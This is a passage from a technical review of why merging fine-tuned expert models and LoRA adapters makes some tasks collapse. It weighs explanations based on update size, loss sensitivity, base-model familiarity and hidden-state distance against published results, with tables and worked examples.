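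| Method | Eight ordinary updates | One large update | One large update after DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 78.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| TIES | 82.0 | 66.4 | 81.0 |
| TSV-M | 92.4 | 80.2 | 91.8 |
| Iso-CTS | 89.7 | 86.2 | 88.9 |
| WUDI-Merging | 93.9 | 52.6 | 93.2 |

Yoshida and colleagues report a loss of up to 14% from a single large update, but their detailed results include falls of 15.6 points for TIES and 41.3 for WUDI-Merging. Iso-CTS lost the least, as expected of a method that removes differences in size, and it lost nothing on the larger ViT-L/14.

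The pattern also appeared in language models. When four GLUE tasks were merged with task arithmetic on Llama-2-7B, one large update cut normalised accuracy from 91.7% to 64.7%, and DisTaC brought it back to 91.1%. All twelve combinations of language model and merging method did worse with a large update.

This is good evidence that one badly matched expert can spoil a merge, but weaker evidence that the size of its update is the reason. Rescaling the large update without distillation removed the size mismatch but closed only a small part of the gap. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the rest to the accuracy lost on the rescaled task itself. Another possibility is that the high learning rate changed the direction of the update as well as its length. Distillation ran at the ordinary learning rate and could have corrected both. The results are also averages over tasks, so we can't tell from them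 whether the seven tasks with small updates lost more than the one with the large update, as the theory predicts.

### Unequal sizes without a forced mismatch

The standard CLIP benchmark doesn't show the effect of unequal update sizes because its experts were all trained with the same recipe. In *Task Alignment*, de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026) measured the update norms of its 20 fully fine-tuned experts and found that they were all similar, with a maximum of 2.79. They then fine-tuned an image model of comparable size for four very different tasks: labelling the parts of a scene, estimating depth, reconstructing human bodies in 3D and locating a camera. The norms of these four updates were all at least 12 and very unequal, and the average update pointed mostly towards the largest.

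Merging worked best for scene labelling and depth estimation, whose updates were the smallest and most alike in size. Adding the body-reconstruction expert made every merging method perform worse and reversed their ranking. For models that label points in LiDAR scans, the 3D maps that laser sensors produce, merging the two experts with the smallest updates also worked best, and adding the one with the largest updates made the results worse.

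Neither comparison isolates the effect of size. Body reconstruction also differs in kind from scene labelling and depth, which both assign a value to every pixel. The two LiDAR experts with small updates, Panda64 and PandaGT, were trained on scans of the same streets with the same 37 labels. Before any merging, the Panda64 expert already outperformed the base model on PandaGT (39.2 against 35.4).

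If unequal size were the main problem, making the updates the same size should help. De Jorge and colleagues tried this on the four image tasks by shrinking every update in each layer to the smallest norm in that layer. Normalised performance was 0.878, against 0.877 for plain averaging and 0.886 for task arithmetic. Equalising could have helped some tasks and hurt others without changing the mean, but it is clearly not a general remedy.

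### Longer training

Adapter size also depends on how long training lasts. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained experts for between 2 and 2,048 steps on eight image tasks with ViT-B/32 and seven language tasks with T5-base. Every merge combined experts with the same number of steps, and they retuned the coefficient each time. They ran the whole experiment once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-8 LoRA adapters on every linear layer. These are mean accuracies for the image tasks, without normalisation:

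| Experts | Method | Best merge | Steps at best merge | Merge after 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | Averaging | 65.9 | 2,048 | 65.9 |
| Fully fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | 72.7 | 256 | 69.8 |
| Fully fine-tuned | TIES | 75.8 | 256 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | Averaging | 65.4 | 128 | 60.3 |
| LoRA | Task arithmetic | 67.0 | 128 | 61.1 |
| LoRA | TIES | 66.9 | 128 | 50.7 |

Longer training improved the experts but made their merges worse, especially with LoRA. Between 128 and 2,048 steps, the LoRA experts gained about one point of accuracy, while their TIES merge lost 16. The base model scores about 48% on these tasks, so the merge kept about half of the adapters' gain over the base model at 128 steps and less than a tenth at 2,048.

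The T5 results were similar. With full fine-tuning, task arithmetic fell from 73.7% at 256 steps to 70.1% at 2,048. With LoRA, it peaked at 68.5% and later lost 3.6 to 4.6 points, and TIES lost 9.9 points. Higher-rank LoRA adapters lost less.

Overall size cannot be the only reason. If longer training only multiplied every update by the same factor, a smaller coefficient in task arithmetic would cancel the change exactly. The updates' directions or relative sizes must also have become less favourable for merging. Overall size may still explain why averaging did not get worse with full fine-tuning. Averaging keeps the coefficient at one eighth, so larger updates partly offset the dilution.

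Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to a small number of hard training examples. They scored each image's difficulty after 32 training steps as the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over ten runs. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of images accounted for more than half of the total loss, so most of the remaining training went into fitting them.

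To check whether the models were memorising these images, they trained 40 models per image task. Each model trained without 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard images, and the selection varied from run to run. An image's memorisation score is the average confidence in its correct label among models that trained on it, minus the average among models that did not. A model that has learned a general rule should be about equally confident whether or not it trained on the image.

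| Difficulty | Score after 256 steps | Score after 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| Medium | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.21 | 0.45 |

This shows convincingly that models memorise hard images late, but the evidence linking this to merging is weaker. More than half of the images that the experts classified correctly and the merged models got wrong came from the hardest 30%. But experts classify hard images by the narrowest margins, so almost any disturbance would affect those images first. And when Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of images from training, the merged models got worse. The model evidently learns something from the hard examples that helps merging, even if fitting them for too long does harm.

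A more useful remedy was to stop training on each task when its validation accuracy levelled off. Fully fine-tuned T5 models reached this point after 485 steps on average, with large differences between tasks, and merging them with task arithmetic gave 75.0%. Training every task for the same number of steps gave 73.7% at best and 70.1% at 2,048 steps, so most of the improvement over 2,048 steps came from training less, and the rest from fitting the length to the task. For the LoRA image adapters, early stopping raised task arithmetic from 61.1% to 68.0% and TIES from 50.7% to 67.1%. The individual experts did no worse, averaging 87.9% with early stopping and 87.6% after 2,048 steps.

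### The same disturbance at different prices

Two tasks can suffer the same change in weights and lose very different amounts. Let e be the difference between the merged weights and the weights of task i's expert. The second-order approximation of the increase in that task's loss is

ΔLᵢ ≈ gᵢᵀe + ½ eᵀHᵢe

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss at the expert's weights and Hᵢ, the Hessian matrix, records how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Yoshida and colleagues apply the same expansion around the base model. Around a fully trained expert the slope is close to zero, which leaves only ½ eᵀHᵢe. With task arithmetic,

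e = −(1 − λ)Δᵢ + λ × (sum of the partners' updates)

The first part is dilution and the second is interference.

If the loss has a curvature of 10 along e, a displacement of length 1 raises it by ½ × 10 × 1² = 5. If the curvature is 0.1, the same displacement raises it by 0.05. The increase is proportional to the square of the length, so a displacement five times as long raises the loss 25 times as much. A short displacement in a direction of high curvature can therefore do as much damage as a long one in a direction of low curvature. However, the approximation holds only for small displacements, and the displacement that makes a task collapse is probably far too large for it.

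An increase in loss produces a wrong answer only when another class outscores the correct one. Suppose an expert gives the correct class a score of 5 and the runner-up 1. A disturbance that reduces the correct class's lead by 3 leaves the answer unchanged, but it would change the answer if the scores were 3 and 1.

This may be why Yoshida and colleagues found that low confidence is a second cause of failure. They retrained all eight image experts with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. The experts were as accurate as before, but the normalised accuracy of their merge fell from 78.0% to 58.3% with task arithmetic and from 92.4% to 68.4% with TSV-M. Two other training techniques that lower confidence had similar effects. Distilling each expert into a more confident copy before merging raised accuracy to 91.8% with TSV-M and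 72.2% with task arithmetic, but slightly lowered it with Iso-CTS.

Language models did not show this consistently. In five of the twelve combinations of model and method, the less confident experts had a higher normalised accuracy after merging. Yoshida and colleagues also prove that, to first order, training of this kind can raise a merged model's loss, but the proof shows only that some coefficients make at least one task worse.

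### Sensitivity to single LoRA directions

Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, measure sensitivity inside LoRA adapters. They split each adapter into its rank-1 pieces bₖaₖᵀ, where bₖ is a column of B and aₖ the matching row of A, and compute

Jᵢₖ = ⟨∇fᵢ(W), bₖaₖᵀ⟩

This is the rate at which task i's loss fᵢ changes as piece k's coefficient increases. It is a first-order measure, computed from the slope of the loss at the merged weights, where the slope is no longer zero. If the loss is roughly quadratic, the slope there is Hᵢe, so the measure reflects both how sharply the loss curves and how far merging has moved the weights from those fine-tuned for the task.

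For eight rank-16 adapters on ViT-B/32, a few combinations of pieces accounted for most of the effect on the losses, and many had hardly any effect. The pieces that most affected the losses also changed substantially depending on whether all tasks counted equally or only one counted. A single coefficient per adapter cannot adjust for this because it scales all of the adapter's pieces equally, whether or not they matter.

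Their method, TARA, learns a coefficient for each piece. Variant A uses the original rank-1 pieces, and variant B first rewrites all the adapters in a shared set of output directions. Both adjust the coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled data more confident, with extra weight on the tasks on which the model does worst. AdaMerging, an earlier method, also trains for confident predictions but learns only one coefficient per task and layer. Iso-C is a simpler method related to Iso-CTS that gives every direction in the summed update the same size. The table gives normalised accuracy in percent.

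| Task | Task arithmetic | AdaMerging | TARA, variant A | TARA, variant B | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 82.1 | 79.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 74.3 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 48.7 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 41.8 | 39.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 73.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.4 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
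| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 71.5 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 96.6 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.0 | 66.6 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 49.6 |
| Mean | 63.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 73.6 |

Variant A improved on task arithmetic by 10.2 points, but AdaMerging had already improved on it by 6.2 with much coarser coefficients. Direction-wise weights therefore account for at most 4 points of the gain, and some of that may come from the extra weight on tasks that were performing poorly. Performance recovered strongly on satellite images, digits and house numbers but barely changed on traffic signs, which had lost the most.

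Iso-C, which takes no account of sensitivity, raised the traffic-sign score by 31 points. That suggests that a few oversized directions in the summed update were outweighing the ones the traffic-sign task needed. Differences in size may therefore matter more between directions than between whole adapters. But making the directions equal in size is risky. In a merge of six LLaMA-3 8B adapters for classifying how two sentences relate, Iso-C lowered mean normalised accuracy from 74.6% to 58.1%.

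TARA variant B raised that mean to 80.3%, but MNLI, one of the weaker tasks, fell from 67.3% of its expert's accuracy to 46.8%. SNLI, the worst task under task arithmetic, stayed at about 41% of its expert's accuracy, or 38% accuracy on a test with three possible answers. AdaMerging did the same damage to MNLI. Training for confident predictions also rewards confident mistakes, which may be why neither method rescued these tasks.

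### Which tasks should lose

In its simple form, the explanation predicts that a task with a small update will lose most when its partners have large ones. This can be tested with LiDAR results from de Jorge and colleagues, who merged four fully fine-tuned models by task arithmetic and then trained a new output layer for each task. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct labels.

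| Dataset | Size of update | Base | Expert | Merged | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Largest | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 61% |
| SemanticKITTI | Between | 55.6 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 76% |
| Panda64 | One of the two smallest | 37.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 85% |
| PandaGT | One of the two smallest | 35.4 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 151% |

The order is the reverse of the prediction, and the task with the largest update kept the smallest share of its gain. The similarity between Panda64 and PandaGT explains some of this, but not why nuScenes did worse than SemanticKITTI. The results on the four image tasks also contradict the prediction. Body reconstruction has a larger update than scene labelling or depth, yet five of the seven merging methods did worse on it than the base model. None of the seven did worse than the base model on scene labelling or depth.

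The formula for e offers a reason. For orthogonal updates, the squared distance between the merged weights and task i's expert is

‖e‖² = λ²S + (1 − 2λ)‖Δᵢ‖²

where S is the sum of all the squared norms. The first term is the same for every task. The second grows with the task's own update when λ is below 0.5 and shrinks with it when λ is above 0.5. For two updates of norms 1 and 5, the distances are:

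| Coefficient | Distance from the small update's expert | Distance from the large update's expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.13 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

At full strength, the large update overwhelms the small one, as the simple theory predicts. At the low coefficients that merges of many tasks usually need, the merged model ends up farthest from the expert with the large update, mainly because that update is scaled down. The best coefficient in the LiDAR experiments was about 0.15. This distance may not do much harm, since Yoshida and colleagues found that experts tolerate a good deal of shrinking. Still, the greater distance would fit the finding in *Will it Merge?* that the least mergeable adapters have larger norms.

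Size also fails to explain why merging harms some of the 20 CLIP experts much more than others, because their updates differ little in norm. Cars was the worst task in Huang and colleagues' merge of 20 ViT-B/32 models. De Jorge and colleagues measured an average norm per layer of 0.6 for its update, the same as for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters whose update was the largest of all. Sensitivity could account for such differences, but showing that would require estimating ½ eᵀHᵢe for every task and comparing the estimates with the losses. Jeong and colleagues' measurements show that sensitivity varies between directions and tasks, but they don't predict which task will collapse.

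## Fourth explanation: tasks the base model knows least

Merging might do the most harm to tasks the base model can't do on its own, because nearly all of the performance on them comes from the adapter. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues make the stronger claim that an adapter survives merging better when the base model already has some of the knowledge the adapter adds, and that this matters more than the size of the update. Their experiment on single facts gives this some support. Their experiment on whole tasks is harder to interpret, because the way they measure success could produce much of the correlation between the base model's prior knowledge and the adapter's survival.

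### The mergeability score

To score an adapter, Rahamim and colleagues merge it with M partners drawn at random and test the merged model on the adapter's own task. They repeat this N times with new partners. The *mergeability score* is the average result:

S = (result of merge 1 + … + result of merge N) ÷ N

If the task is a single question, the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an adapter that succeeds in four out of five merges scores 0.8. If the task is a whole test set, the result is the merged model's accuracy. All merges used KnOTS except those done to compare methods.

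Adapters differ in how often they merge successfully, by more than chance would explain. If every merge had the same chance of success, the scores would follow a binomial distribution. At a success rate of one half, for example, only about 3% of adapters would succeed five times out of five. The actual scores did not fit such a distribution. But they also depend on the size of the merge. Fewer adapters scored zero with 10 partners than with 50, and when only five adapters were merged, those with high scores did not reliably do better than those with low ones.

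### One fact per adapter

The first experiment used PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, works and places. The team made them multiple-choice, with eight options each. Llama-3.2-3B, the base model, answered 1,107 of the 1,931 questions correctly. For each of the other 824, the team trained a separate adapter on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. Each adapter changed only one weight matrix in one layer, which is unusual. In 639 cases the adapter corrected the answer, and only those adapters went into the merges, with 50 partners each.

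The best predictor of an adapter's score was the gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its preferred wrong answer and to the right answer. Adapters with smaller gaps scored higher. The same pattern appeared with Qwen-2.5-3B, with adapters of lower and higher rank, and with full fine-tuning. The size of the update had little relation to the score, with a rank correlation of 0.10 for the norm and 0.09 for the largest singular value. The length of the Wikipedia text and how well the base model could predict it did not matter either.

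In this experiment the base model gets every question wrong and the expert gets every question right, so the mergeability score equals the average retained gain. A familiar fact therefore can't score well just because the base model would have answered correctly.

But the pattern could arise even if merging weakened every adapter equally. Suppose the base model prefers a wrong answer by a gap g, and the expert prefers the right answer by a lead m. The adapter has then shifted the preference toward the right answer by g + m, and the merged model answers correctly only if it keeps more than g ÷ (g + m) of that shift. With a gap of 0.1 and a lead of 0.5, it must keep about 17% of the shift. With a gap of 0.4 and a lead of 0.1, it must keep 80%. A merge that kept 30% of both shifts would get the first question right and the second wrong. The adapters with high scores started with a smaller gap,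 and training raised the probability of the right answer further.

If this is what happens, prior knowledge reduces how much of an adapter has to survive merging, without making the adapter more robust. The merged model still loses the fact when too little survives, so the effect matters to its users. Horoi and colleagues found that merged models forget hard images, which may be a similar case within one task, since they rated difficulty when the model had barely changed from the base model.

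The relation disappeared when Rahamim and colleagues merged the Qwen adapters by plain averaging. Nearly every adapter either always succeeded or always failed, and they suggest that this left too few intermediate scores to show a trend. Averaging cuts each of 51 adapters to about a fiftieth of its trained strength, yet it gave more perfect scores than TIES or KnOTS. The merged model may have answered some questions correctly because of something the partners had in common, such as training on encyclopedia pages, with little help from the question's own adapter. Merging the 50 partners without that adapter would test this.

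Zhou and colleagues criticise the study for relying on LoRA adapters and mainly on one merging method, KnOTS. The appendix covers full fine-tuning and two other merging methods, but only on PopQA.

### Whole tasks

The second experiment used adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, the collection that Cao and colleagues sampled for their 25 groups. Rahamim and colleagues kept the 81 tasks whose experts gave exactly the right answer at least 99% of the time. They merged each adapter with ten random partners and repeated this five times. Tasks on which the base model was more accurate had higher mergeability scores. This was also true when they included weaker experts.

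The size of the update again showed no steady relation to the score, except that the lowest-scoring adapters had larger updates on average. The team sorted the adapters by score into five equal bands. In the lowest band, with scores below 0.2, the norm averaged 1.15 and the largest singular value 0.78. In the other four bands, the norm averaged between 0.57 and 0.73 and the largest singular value between 0.40 and 0.52.

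The adapters that merged worst were much larger than the rest. The simple version of the size explanation predicts the opposite, that large adapters dominate a merge and so keep their performance. Size may also be correlated with familiarity, because a model probably has to change more to learn a task it can't do at all, and group averages can't separate the two effects.

Training data mattered in this experiment, unlike in PopQA. Adapters scored higher when the base model could already predict their training text well, which is nearly a second measure of prior knowledge. They also scored higher when their training texts were longer. The team attributes the difference from PopQA to these adapters having trained on text in the same format as the test, whereas the PopQA adapters trained on encyclopedia pages.

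### When equal retained gain looks like collapse

For whole tasks, the mergeability score is the merged model's accuracy, which includes whatever the base model could do before any training. This alone can create a correlation. Take two experts that both score 99%, one for a task on which the base model scores 80% and one for a task on which it scores 5%. Suppose merging keeps 30% of each adapter's gain:

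| | Familiar task | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 5% |
| Expert | 99% | 99% |
| Gain from the adapter | 19 points | 94 points |
| Merged model | 80 + 0.3 × 19 = 85.7% | 5 + 0.3 × 94 = 33.2% |
| Relative loss | 13% | 66% |

The unfamiliar task seems to have collapsed while the familiar one came through well, although merging did the same thing to both adapters. In general, if R is the retained gain,

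relative loss = (1 − R) × (1 − base score ÷ expert score)

When R is the same for every task, the relative loss depends only on how much of the expert's score the base model already had.

A real merge comes very close to this. In *LoRAccord*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of merging the eight LoRA adapters for CLIP ViT-B/32 that were published with KnOTS. One was RegMean, which calculates the update for each layer that best reproduces every expert's output on sample inputs from its own task. Their own method, LoRAccord, makes a similar calculation but records the inputs in the base model, then sets the strength of the merged update by checking how often the merged model agrees with each adapter on unlabelled images. The retained gains below are calculated from their accuracies. The table leaves out SUN397, where the adapter added only 1.3 points.

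| Task | Base | Expert | Normalised accuracy, task arithmetic | Retained gain, task arithmetic | Retained gain, RegMean | Retained gain, LoRAccord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 31.5 | 96.0 | 39.3% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32.7 | 92.9 | 41.0% | 9% | 49% | 47% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 45.0 | 99.7 | 49.2% | 7% | −13% | 55% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.0 | 99.3 | 52.6% | 8% | 80% | 75% |
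| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 60.3 | 88.0 | 71.4% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| DTD (textures) | 43.5 | 57.8 | 73.9% | −5% | −42% | 7% |
| Cars | 59.5 | 74.1 | 81.8% | 8% | −8% | 24% |

With task arithmetic, six tasks kept between 7% and 10% of their gain, yet their normalised accuracy ranged from 39% to 82%. Across all eight tasks, normalised accuracy had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the base model's share of the expert's score. The merge removed nearly all of the gain from both the house-number and car adapters, even though house numbers had the lowest normalised accuracy and cars had one of the highest. On the larger ViT-L/14, the retained gains varied more, from −4% to 22%.

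With the better merging methods, the tasks the base model knew least kept more of their gain from fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. With LoRAccord, the four tasks where the base model scored lowest relative to the expert kept between 47% and 75% of their gain, while the other three in the table kept between 7% and 26%. RegMean gave a similar result except on EuroSAT.

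Fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models show the same reversal even with task arithmetic. The accuracies in *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) imply that the merged model kept 74% of the fine-tuning gain for house numbers, 56% for traffic signs, 62% for satellite images and 95% for digits. It kept 17% for aerial images and 19% for textures, and was less accurate than the base model on cars and scenes. So an unfamiliar task is not generally harder to merge, at least in vision. Digits may be easy to recognise once a model has learned roughly what to look for, in which case part of an update is enough.

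It is unclear how much of the Lots-of-LoRAs correlation arises in this way. Rahamim and colleagues also plotted the drop in accuracy after merging against base accuracy, but the drop has the same problem, because a task that gained 94 points has more to lose than one that gained 19. Dividing each task's drop by its gain would answer the question. Even without that calculation, the individual scores could rule out the possibility that every task kept the same share of its gain. Some tasks had merged accuracies below 20%, so that share would have to be below about 20%. Every task with a merged accuracy above 80% would then need a base accuracy of at least 75%.

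Equal retained gain also can't explain why a merged model would score below the base model, as happened on WikiQA in Yadav and colleagues' T5-large merge and on code in Zhu's merge of six adapters. Both scores fell even though the base model was good at the task.

### Giving unfamiliar tasks more weight

Rahamim and colleagues turned their finding into a merging method. Instead of averaging the adapters equally, it gives each task a coefficient that grows as the base model's accuracy on that task falls:

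wᵢ = exp((1 − accuracyᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all tasks)

The coefficients add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal they are, and a lower value favours the unfamiliar tasks more strongly.

The method was tested on four Lots-of-LoRAs tasks. The base model had low accuracy on two of them and high accuracy on the other two. The two low-accuracy tasks kept more of their performance than in a plain average. Performance fell slightly on one of the high-accuracy tasks and did not change on the other.

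This is a sensible way to divide a limited total, but the result would be the same if adapters for unfamiliar tasks were no more fragile than others. In the invented example below, the adapters don't interfere, and each keeps a share of its gain equal to its coefficient. The experts score 99%, and τ is 0.5.

| Tasks | Base | Coefficient, plain | Merged, plain | Coefficient, weighted | Merged, weighted |
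|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unfamiliar | 5% | 0.25 | 28.5% | 0.41 | 43.4% |
| Two familiar | 80% | 0.25 | 84.8% | 0.09 | 81.7% |

Weighting raises the mean from 56.6% to 62.6%. The unfamiliar tasks gain 15 points each and the familiar ones lose only 3, because the adapters for unfamiliar tasks add more to the base model.

The method would work better if it based each adapter's coefficient on the gain that adapter can provide. On the CLIP tasks, the base model scores 43.5% on textures and 48.0% on handwritten digits, so both adapters would get similar coefficients. Yet the digits adapter adds 51 points and the textures adapter only 14.

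### Knowledge that only one model holds

Familiar tasks may also survive merging because every expert contains the base model's knowledge, and averaging preserves whatever all the models share. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) studied this in *Fuse to Forget* by averaging fine-tuned versions of the language models BERT and GPT-2 rather than LoRA adapters.

Six BERT models were first trained to classify film reviews, each with a different artificial shortcut, such as a special token in the text that determined the answer. The averaged model classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate models, but its accuracy on the shortcuts fell to around chance. When two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the averaged model kept the shared shortcut almost intact and lost the other two.

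They then trained three GPT-2 models on 3,000 news articles each, of which 1,000 were the same for all three. They measured memorisation with a ratio that is 1.00 for the base model and falls as a model learns a text by heart:

| Model | Articles only it had seen | Articles all three had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three | about 0.66 | 0.24 |

The average therefore kept about 44% of the drop in the ratio for articles that one model had seen, and 97% for articles that all three had seen.

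This supports the idea that a merge first loses knowledge that only one model has, but dilution could explain most of the loss, since averaging cuts a change made by one model to a third and leaves a change made by all three intact. Zaman and colleagues also found that shared knowledge tended to rely on similar weights across models, while unshared knowledge relied on separate ones, so the unshared shortcuts probably weren't lost because the models changed the same weights in conflicting ways. The other models may still have contributed to the forgetting, because each GPT-2 model on its own had a ratio of about 1.5 on articles that only another model had seen, meaning it assigned them a lower probability than the base model did. Averaging one of these models with two copies of the base model would show how much of the forgetting was due to dilution.

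## Fifth explanation: incompatible internal representations

Two experts can turn the same sentence into very different hidden states, and a single merged model cannot reproduce both. Cao and colleagues think this is why merges collapse. On their view, a task is at risk when its expert's hidden states differ greatly from those of the other experts in the merge. Comparing hidden states should also avoid an error of weight-based measures, which wrongly predict interference when updates conflict on weights that matter to neither task.

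### Measuring the distance

Cao and colleagues take five examples from each task in the merge, run all of them through every expert, and compare the hidden states of the last layer. The average distance between experts i and j is dᵢⱼ. They rescale the distances within the group to get a *hidden-state similarity*:

HiddenSim(i, j) = (largest distance − dᵢⱼ) ÷ (largest distance − smallest distance)

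The closest pair of experts scores 1 and the farthest pair scores 0. A task's *merging difficulty score* (MDS) is the reciprocal of its expert's average similarity to its partners:

MDSᵢ = 1 ÷ (average of HiddenSim(i, j) over all partners j)

Suppose that experts A and B are 2 apart, A and C are 8 apart, and B and C are 10 apart.

| Expert | Similarities to partners | Average | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|
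| A | 1 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 0.25 and 0 | 0.125 | 8 |

C is far from both of the others, and taking the reciprocal exaggerates this. The score is practical because it gives every task its own value and one can compute it before merging.

The rescaling makes the score hard to compare between groups. Three experts with distances of 100, 101 and 102 get the same similarities as three with distances of 1, 2 and 3. The choice of layer is also debatable, because a language model computes its next word from the last hidden state. Two experts trained to answer in different words must therefore differ there, even if they process the question in much the same way. In a group of eight, 30 of the 40 examples used to compare two experts come from neither expert's task.

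### Twenty-eight pairs of models

Cao and colleagues compared this measure with the four weight measures described earlier by merging every pair of their eight Qwen2.5-3B models for GLUE. The table gives the p-value for the correlation between each measure and the loss from merging. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated.

| Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | SLERP | DARE |
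|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Magnitude change | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.085 | 0.834 |
| Magnitude change, opposite signs only | 0.170 | 0.235 | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| Sign disagreement | 0.460 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.408 | 0.882 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.459 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.444 | 0.635 |

Hidden-state similarity correlates with loss at p < 0.05 for every method except DARE, while the weight measures do not reach that threshold for any method. This is the best direct evidence for the explanation, but the sample is small. With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and 0.006 to about 0.51. Hidden-state similarity therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in loss. The pairs also overlap, with each model appearing in seven of them, so one model that merges badly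 with all the others would affect a quarter of the data. The true p-values are probably higher as a result.

A high p-value does not show that a measure has no effect, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The magnitude-change ratio's p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. A test on 28 pairs would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two-thirds of the time.

The four weight measures also don't capture the absolute size of the updates, since each is a ratio that stays the same when both updates are multiplied by ten. We therefore can't use the comparison to determine whether absolute size matters.

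A later study suggests that it does. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, use a score that keeps the scale:

score = c × √(I ÷ K)

K is the number of models, c is the coefficient applied to their average update, and I is the variance of the updates across the models, averaged over the weights. For example, updates of 0.5 and −0.5 to the same weight have a variance of 0.25. Making the updates ten times as large makes the variance a hundred times as large.

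Lee and colleagues tested the score on 22 merges of fully fine-tuned language models. Seven merges severely damaged the model as a whole, and fifteen did almost no damage. A single threshold on the score identified five of the seven damaging merges and flagged none of the other fifteen. They also fixed the threshold and predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before evaluating them, and twelve of the predictions were correct. Measured sign conflict was higher in the harmless merges, the opposite of what a predictor of damage should show.

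So the claim that failure can't be predicted from the weights is too broad. However, the result from Lee and colleagues concerns the breakdown of whole models, and the five merges they caught had enormous updates. Those merges scored at least 18 times as high as any harmless merge. Update size alone also separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the variance adds little. Nor can a single score for the whole merge be used to predict which task will collapse when the others survive.

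### Groups of eight

The merging difficulty score is meant to do exactly that. Cao and colleagues computed it for the eight Qwen2.5-3B models and for three of their 25 groups of LoRA adapters. These are the GLUE results with averaging:

| Task | MDS | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.47 | 2.4% |
| CoLA | 1.56 | 2.1% |
| QNLI | 1.68 | 8.2% |
| SST-2 | 1.72 | 1.8% |
| RTE | 1.73 | 5.6% |
| MRPC | 1.78 | 15.6% |
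| QQP | 2.51 | 25.7% |
| WNLI | 4.89 | 48.1% |

The three tasks with the highest scores lost the most, in the same order as their scores. The correlation is still about 0.90 without WNLI, but drops to about 0.63 when QQP is also left out. In all four groups, the collapsed task had by far the highest score. If the score were unrelated to the damage, the chance of picking the right task out of eight all four times would be 1 in 4,096.

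The score seems useful for finding a single outlier but not for ranking the other tasks. In LoRA group (b), the collapsed task scored 8.15. The tasks that lost 40% and 30% with averaging scored only 1.94 and 1.62, lower than a task on which the merged model beat its expert (2.22). Cao and colleagues report a significant correlation for this group (p = 0.029), using each task's smallest loss under any method. That correlation is 0.76 across all eight tasks, but it falls to −0.16 when the collapsed task is excluded.

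An outlier may be far from the base model without being incompatible with its partners. Suppose that one expert shifts the base model's hidden state by 5, seven others shift it by 1, and all the shifts are at right angles to one another. The first expert is then √26 ≈ 5.1 from each of the others, which are only √2 ≈ 1.4 from one another. The high score reflects the size of one expert's shift and doesn't measure how well the experts fit together.

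Such an expert could lose its task through dilution alone. Suppose averaging the weights also averages the hidden states, seven experts give the same state as the base model, and the eighth gives a state 10 units away. The average is 1.25 units from the seven and 8.75 from the eighth, so the eighth task is harmed most. Merging the eighth expert with seven copies of the base model would do the same harm. Comparing each expert's distance from the base model with its distance from its partners would help to distinguish dilution from incompatibility, but Cao and colleagues report only the distance from its partners.

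### A theorem about distance

Cao and colleagues also try to prove that distance between experts limits how well any merge can work. The theorem uses three quantities:

- dist(i, j)² is the squared distance between the hidden states of experts i and j, averaged over inputs.
- Δ is the largest dist(i, j) in the group.
- δ is the *distortion* of a merged model, meaning the average squared distance between its hidden states and those of the expert it reproduces worst.

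The paper's theorem shows that some weighted average of the experts does at least as well as Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)), where d is the length of the hidden state. The introduction instead presents this value as a floor that no weighted average can beat, but the actual floor is lower, at Δ²/4.

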